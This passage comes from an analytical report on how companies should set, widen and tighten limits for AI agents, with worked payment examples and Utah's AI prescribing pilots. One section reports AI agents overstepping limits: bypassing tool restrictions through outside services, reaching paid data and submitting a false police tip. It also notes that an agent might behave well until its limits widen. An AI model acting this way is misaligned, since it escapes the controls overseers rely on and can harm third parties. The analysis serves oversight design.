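Frederick Schauer gives the best reply in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but an unreliable decision-maker who is free to look for exceptions may give the wrong answer more often. Suppose the delivery-note rule wrongly delays 10 payments out of 1,000, costing $500 each, or $5,000 in total. An agent with more discretion would wrongly delay only 2 of those payments, but it would also accept 2 false excuses from fraudsters, costing $5,400 each. Its mistakes would cost $11,800, so the company should keep the rule.

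If each delay instead stopped a production line and cost $5,000, the rule would cost $50,000, while the agent's mistakes would cost only $20,800. Discretion would then be better, even though the agent would be no more reliable. The company might do better still if the agent held the payment and asked someone, as long as that person could answer before the line stopped.

High-stakes cases make the choice harder because they tend to be rare, so the person who writes the rule has little experience of them, and the agent may have no more. Fraudsters also know that an unforeseen emergency is a good excuse, so the cases where an agent is most inclined to make an exception will include many of those where it shouldn't.

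### Agents that find another way

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including getting around limits on their tools, accessing data that required a fee, and submitting sensitive forms (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic classed most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The known cases had minimal effects, and Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

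A tighter limit can increase harm if the agent looks for ways around it. Suppose a company forbids a type of payment that goes wrong 1% of the time. If the agent finds another way to pay in 5% of these cases, and 30% of those payments go wrong, then 1.5% of cases end in a wrong payment, up from 1% without the ban. If the agent found another way in only 1% of cases, the rate would fall to 0.3% and the ban would help.

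Anthropic's report doesn't show which of these is more realistic. "Most" is a share of the unintended actions that the company found, so its models may still have stopped at the great majority of the restrictions they met. Not every case supports looser limits, either. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The model probably needed tighter limits from the start because its task was so open-ended.

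The report does show that a limit is weak when it exists only as an instruction. An agent that tries hard to finish its task may treat "don't use the paid database" as another obstacle. A statement about the agent's surroundings is even weaker than an instruction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the earlier cybersecurity tests, in which only the instructions ruled out internet access. If the system had cut the connection, the models could not have harmed outsiders.

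Software limits can also have gaps, because a limit built into one tool covers only that tool. In the October cases, some models got around such a limit by using an outside service. Putting the limit on the thing the company wants to protect, such as the bank account, is safer because it applies whichever program the agent uses. People also bypass limits that get in their way, as many Claude Code users have done, so the company should check that the agent can still do its normal work within them.

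Instructions are still useful for limits that software can't recognise, such as a ban on paying for work the company never wanted. They can also cover what the agent should do when it gets stuck. If the agent knows that "I couldn't pay this bill, and here is why" is an acceptable result, it can report that instead of looking for another way to pay it.

After a block, the software can either let the agent try again, as Claude Code's reviewer does, or end the task. Trying again can lead to a safer route, as it did after some refusals by Codex's reviewer. Ending the task wastes the work already done but keeps the agent from finding a worse route. The company could let its agent try again when it can't match a $20 bill, and end the task when the agent tries to send money to a blocked account.

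Anthropic responded to the October findings with both kinds of limit. Fortune reports that it is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. But the company said in a statement that training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but the evaluations can no longer show how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers use it.

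### When high stakes favour more discretion

Higher stakes are a reason to give an agent more discretion when they increase the harm from waiting or refusing more than they increase the harm from a wrong action. In the packing film example, if running short costs the company nine times as much as over-ordering by the same amount, the best cap on the agent's orders rises from $90,000 to about $96,700.

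The argument also requires that the agent decide better than anyone the company could ask in time. If a manager can see the same screen and answer within two minutes, most of the reason to let the agent disconnect the warehouse itself is gone. That reason remains if the manager takes an hour to answer or knows only what the agent reported.

Someone must be able to undo the action, or at least limit its damage, because the agent will sometimes be wrong. The company also needs to find out whether the agent was right. An auditor could check this for boxes of paper in Punjab, but the company may wait years to learn whether its safety consultants gave good advice. Slow approval is therefore a poor reason to let the agent hire them without asking.

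Finally, the higher stakes must not give the agent or an attacker much more reason to misuse the agent's discretion. A fraudster gains little from an agent that can disconnect a computer, but a lot from one that can send $200,000 without approval.

A $200,000 payment to a new bank account fails most of these tests. Waiting until morning usually does little harm, and the money may be impossible to recover once the agent sends it. But the same facts are also a reason to let the agent hold the payment without asking. As payments get larger, the agent could have more freedom to hold them and less to send them. A mistaken hold can leave an honest supplier unable to pay its staff, so the agent should tell a person at once, and the hold should expire after a day unless that person renews it.

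## How should limits be set, and what record justifies widening them?

The company could let its agent hold payments without asking but require approval before it sends large ones. It would then have to decide what amount counts as large and whether a year of good work should raise that amount. Claude Code's users tend to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, which may reflect habit as much as the agent's record. Two papers from 2026 propose more explicit rules.

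### Two schemes for setting limits

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that share work with AI systems, asks four questions about each task: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI system has done this type of task before. A matrix converts the answers into one of four levels:

1. A person does the work with the AI system's help.
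2. The AI system does the work and a person reviews all of it before anyone uses it.
3. A person checks a sample afterwards, starting at 20%.
4. The AI system works alone within set bounds, and people audit it from time to time.

Some tasks are closed to AI systems altogether. At every level, a named person answers for the result.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) sets limits on individual actions. Its "delegation envelope" is the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action qualifies if it matches the request, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure and is within the agent's authority. Since these conditions are often uncertain, the agent may act only if the probability that all four hold reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action.

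Armesto and Kolb don't say how sure an agent should be before it pays without asking, but the cost of asking suggests a threshold. If asking costs $5 and always establishes whether a payment is authorised, and an unauthorised payment loses the whole amount, the agent should pay without asking only when the chance that the payment is unauthorised is below $5 divided by the amount. The table applies both schemes to bills from a known supplier that match an order and a delivery note.

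| Payment | HAIF, untested agent | HAIF, established record | HAIF, mature record | Envelope, confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Helps a person, as a trial | Pays; a person checks a sample | Pays alone within bounds | 90% |
| $5,000 | Helps a person, as a trial | A person reviews first | Pays; a person checks a sample | 99.9% |
| $150,000 | Not allowed | A person reviews first | A person reviews first | 99.997% |

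If the four conditions are independent, an agent that is 99% sure of each is about 96% sure that all four hold. It could pay the $50 bill but would have to ask about the $5,000 one. For the $150,000 bill, it would need to be so confident that nobody could tell whether its confidence was accurate. The model that sorted tools in Yan's study was rarely unsure, even when its answers changed from run to run.

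Fixed conditions are more practical for large payments, and Armesto and Kolb use them in their main example. A travel agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and must ask about anything else. Like the threshold with an escape clause, this rule leaves a way to approve a larger amount. Armesto and Kolb also require limits on sequences of actions. The company might let its agent draft payments and approve them, but not do both for the same bill.

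The schemes can lead to different decisions about the same bill. If a $50 bill arrived with new bank details, a company that used HAIF to set one level for all small bills would let a mature agent pay it. The envelope would probably block the payment, because the evidence for the new account is weak. Under HAIF, a person handles the $60 telephone bill that nobody can verify, however good the agent's record is. This would use a clerk's time without making the bill any easier to check.

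HAIF also has a problem with large payments. An AI system's rating can improve only through evidence from the same type of task, but the matrix bars an untested system from high-consequence tasks. If the company treats $150,000 payments as a separate type, its agent can never start building a record on them. If it treats all payments as one type, the agent can qualify to prepare $150,000 payments by handling $50 bills.

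Neither scheme has much evidence behind it, so both are useful mainly as lists of what to consider. Bara demonstrates HAIF on an invented six-person software team and describes its numbers as informed estimates that need testing. Armesto and Kolb propose an experiment but do not report running one, and both are executives at the company that develops two of the systems they cite as examples.

### What a clean record proves

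HAIF recommends at least three work cycles before an agent moves from the first level to the second, five more before the third, and eight more before the fourth. It also requires an error rate below a set threshold and no critical errors. But the number of cycles is a poor measure of evidence, because one team may pay 800 bills in a cycle and another only five.

The number of checked payments is a better measure. If each payment fails independently with probability p, the chance that n payments all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n checked payments with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, 300 checked payments with no failure give a bound of about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate above 1% would produce at least one failure in 300 payments more than 95% of the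 time.

If a failure costs L, the bound on the average loss per payment is 3L/n. To keep the bound below an acceptable amount, t, the company needs more than 3L/t clean payments. In the table, t is $1 and the agent is assumed to pay 400 bills a week.

| Loss from one failure | Clean payments needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 150 | 2 working days |
| $5,000 | 15,000 | 9 months |
| $10,000 | 30,000 | 17 months |
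| $100,000 | 300,000 | 14 years |
| $150,000 | 450,000 | 22 years |

The company could accept a larger average loss on larger payments. If it set t at $5, the cost of asking, it would need 90,000 clean payments before letting the agent send $150,000 without asking. It would need the same number to confirm the 99.997% confidence in the earlier table.

Reducing the loss is usually quicker than building a longer record. Because the company recovers most of a duplicate payment, paying a $10,000 bill twice costs it $550. It then needs only 1,650 clean payments, about a month's worth, to show that the average loss from duplicates is below $1 per payment.

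A company that insists on a perfect record will also reject some good agents. With L at $10,000 and t at $1, an agent that fails once in 10,000 payments is just acceptable. An agent that fails a third as often still has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 payments. The company can continue the trial after one failure, but that failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 payments in total instead of 30,000.

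The formula covers only failures that someone would notice. If a clerk checks a fifth of the payments, only that fifth counts towards n. If the clerk catches 15% of errors, the company needs almost seven times as many checked payments for the same bound. The consultancy's safety advice may therefore never produce a useful record.

The bound also holds only if errors are independent across payments, and errors like the misread fuel surcharge are not. For this kind of mistake, 30,000 payments to 400 suppliers may be closer to 400 tests than to 30,000, which would make the bound 0.75% of suppliers instead of 0.01% of bills.

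### Larger tasks and new models

A record on small payments may not transfer to large ones. If the agent's 30,000 clean payments include only 20 above $100,000, those 20 alone put an upper bound of about 15% on the error rate for large payments, which allows an average loss of $15,000 on a $100,000 payment. The other 29,980 are relevant only if large bills go wrong for the same reasons as small ones, and often they don't. A large bill may depend on a contract with staged payments and penalties, and fraudsters have more reason to forge it.

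A fraudster who knows that good records earn higher limits could send small, honest bills for a year before sending a large false one. An agent with a goal of its own would have a similar reason to behave well until its limits widened, so a clean record could not rule out such a goal.

The company can collect evidence about large payments without letting the agent send them. The agent could prepare each payment independently while the finance director decides as usual, and the company could compare the results. The company could also test the agent on 300 old bills, some with forged bank details or altered amounts. If the agent handled all 300 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for similar bills would be about 1%, at 95% confidence.

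A new model version weakens the record because a different system made the earlier payments. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the agent can make only about 5,200 payments on each version. If t is $1, a clean record of that length supports limits only where a failure would cost less than about $1,700.

The company can still use the old record to test the new version. It could run both versions on the last 5,200 bills and have a clerk examine only the ones they treat differently. If there are 30, the clerk could check them in an afternoon. This wouldn't show how the new version responds to a type of fraud that never appeared in the old bills, so the company should still start with lower limits, but it should raise them faster than it did the first time.

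### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is giving AI systems more discretion in stages, in work where a mistake can harm a patient. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system writes first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

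If the physicians find no errors, the bound is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams. If a wrong cream costs a patient $200 in discomfort and another appointment, a 0.6% error rate costs $1.20 per patient on average. If an error cost $50,000, the same rate would cost $300 per patient.

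The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds other protections. It lasts 12 months, forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm its AI system's output causes, and provides for outside auditors.

Nolla's pilot is too new for useful results, but the state has published some from an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system handles renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed, requires physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. With no errors,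 the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first phase and 0.24% after the second.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that in the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed these cases, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

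The 97% figure is biased upward, because the second physician could overturn a disagreement but apparently didn't re-examine the agreements. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the patient would have been harmed. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Physicians still had to authorise every renewal then, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the AI system would perform alone.

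The AI system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could save patients time, but the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover the cases that the original system referred and the tuned one would approve.

Another weakness is that one schedule covers about 190 drugs, from vitamin C to rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. If one patient in 100 takes rivaroxaban, only about 12 of the first 1,250 patients will be taking it. Twelve cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 20%. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be much better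 evidence, but the signed agreement counts 250 patients across all classes.

It is also unclear how much evidence the second phase will produce. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases instead of all of them. If so, 1,000 patients would add only about 100 reviewed cases, and the final bound would be about 0.9% instead of 0.24%.

The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report, including how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no minimum scores. The phases depend on the number of patients, so reaching the 250th patient could move the pilot forward whether physicians agreed 91% of the time or 99%. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the agreement, and called for its suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot but said it could change or cancel it if Doctronic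 missed safety benchmarks. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law, published in November, that would define what counts as a review. A licensed clinician would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Approving a hundred prescriptions as a batch would not meet that standard, and would also be poor evidence for giving the AI system more freedom.

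### When to tighten limits again

HAIF makes limits slow to widen and quick to tighten, because teams under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more. A critical error lowers the agent's level at once, as does an error rate above the threshold for two cycles in a row. Any team member can lower the level without formal approval.

Tightening limits quickly can also do harm, because an overcautious clerk could keep the agent at the lowest level and delay hundreds of correct payments. The company could let anyone tighten a limit for a week, after which the tighter limit would lapse unless the finance director renewed it. Tomašev and colleagues note that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error, which is a reason to agree on the triggers before anything goes wrong.

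After an incident, the cause of the error matters more than the number of errors. One mistyped amount in 30,000 payments is consistent with a reliable agent. One payment to a fraudster who forged a supplier's letter is more serious, because the fraudster will try the same letter again. The company should immediately stop the agent from paying new accounts, but it has no reason to stop it from paying the courier bills.

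A rising error rate is harder to notice. Suppose a clerk checks 50 payments each cycle and the threshold is 2%. If the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance that the next two cycles both exceed the threshold is only about 52%. The clerk would find the change sooner with a larger sample. HAIF also lowers the level when the team no longer has enough people to check the work, so the company should tighten limits if its only experienced clerk goes on leave. Bara would also have people occasionally do the work without AI so they can still recognise mistakes.

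A company should review an agent's existing permissions whenever it gives the agent a new tool. Armesto and Kolb point out that adding a tool changes the set of possible actions, so a rule that was safe before may no longer be. For example, letting an agent pay any account in the supplier list is fairly safe while only a clerk can edit the list. If the agent can edit the list too, it can add any account and then pay it. The company should require approval for the agent's edits and check every other permission that depends on the list.

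An agent's past record can become weaker evidence of how it will perform when its surroundings change, even if the agent stays the same. The company might adopt a new accounting system, take on its first supplier in another country, or learn that someone has hacked a supplier's email. Tomašev and colleagues argue that fixed checks suit stable conditions, while uncertain ones call for people to step in as problems arise. The company might return the affected payments to full review until the agent has handled a few hundred correctly, and keep the existing limits on other payments.

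A rise in refused actions can give an early warning. Armesto and Kolb list refused permissions and repeated attempts among the signs that an agent's task or authority isn't clear enough. If the payment software normally refuses about four actions a week, chance alone would produce ten or more in fewer than 1% of weeks, so after a week like that someone should read the refused requests before changing any limit. If the agent keeps trying other routes to a blocked account, the company should suspend the agent's access to payments. But if most of the refusals are for correct bills just above a cap because packing film has become more expensive, the cap is too low.
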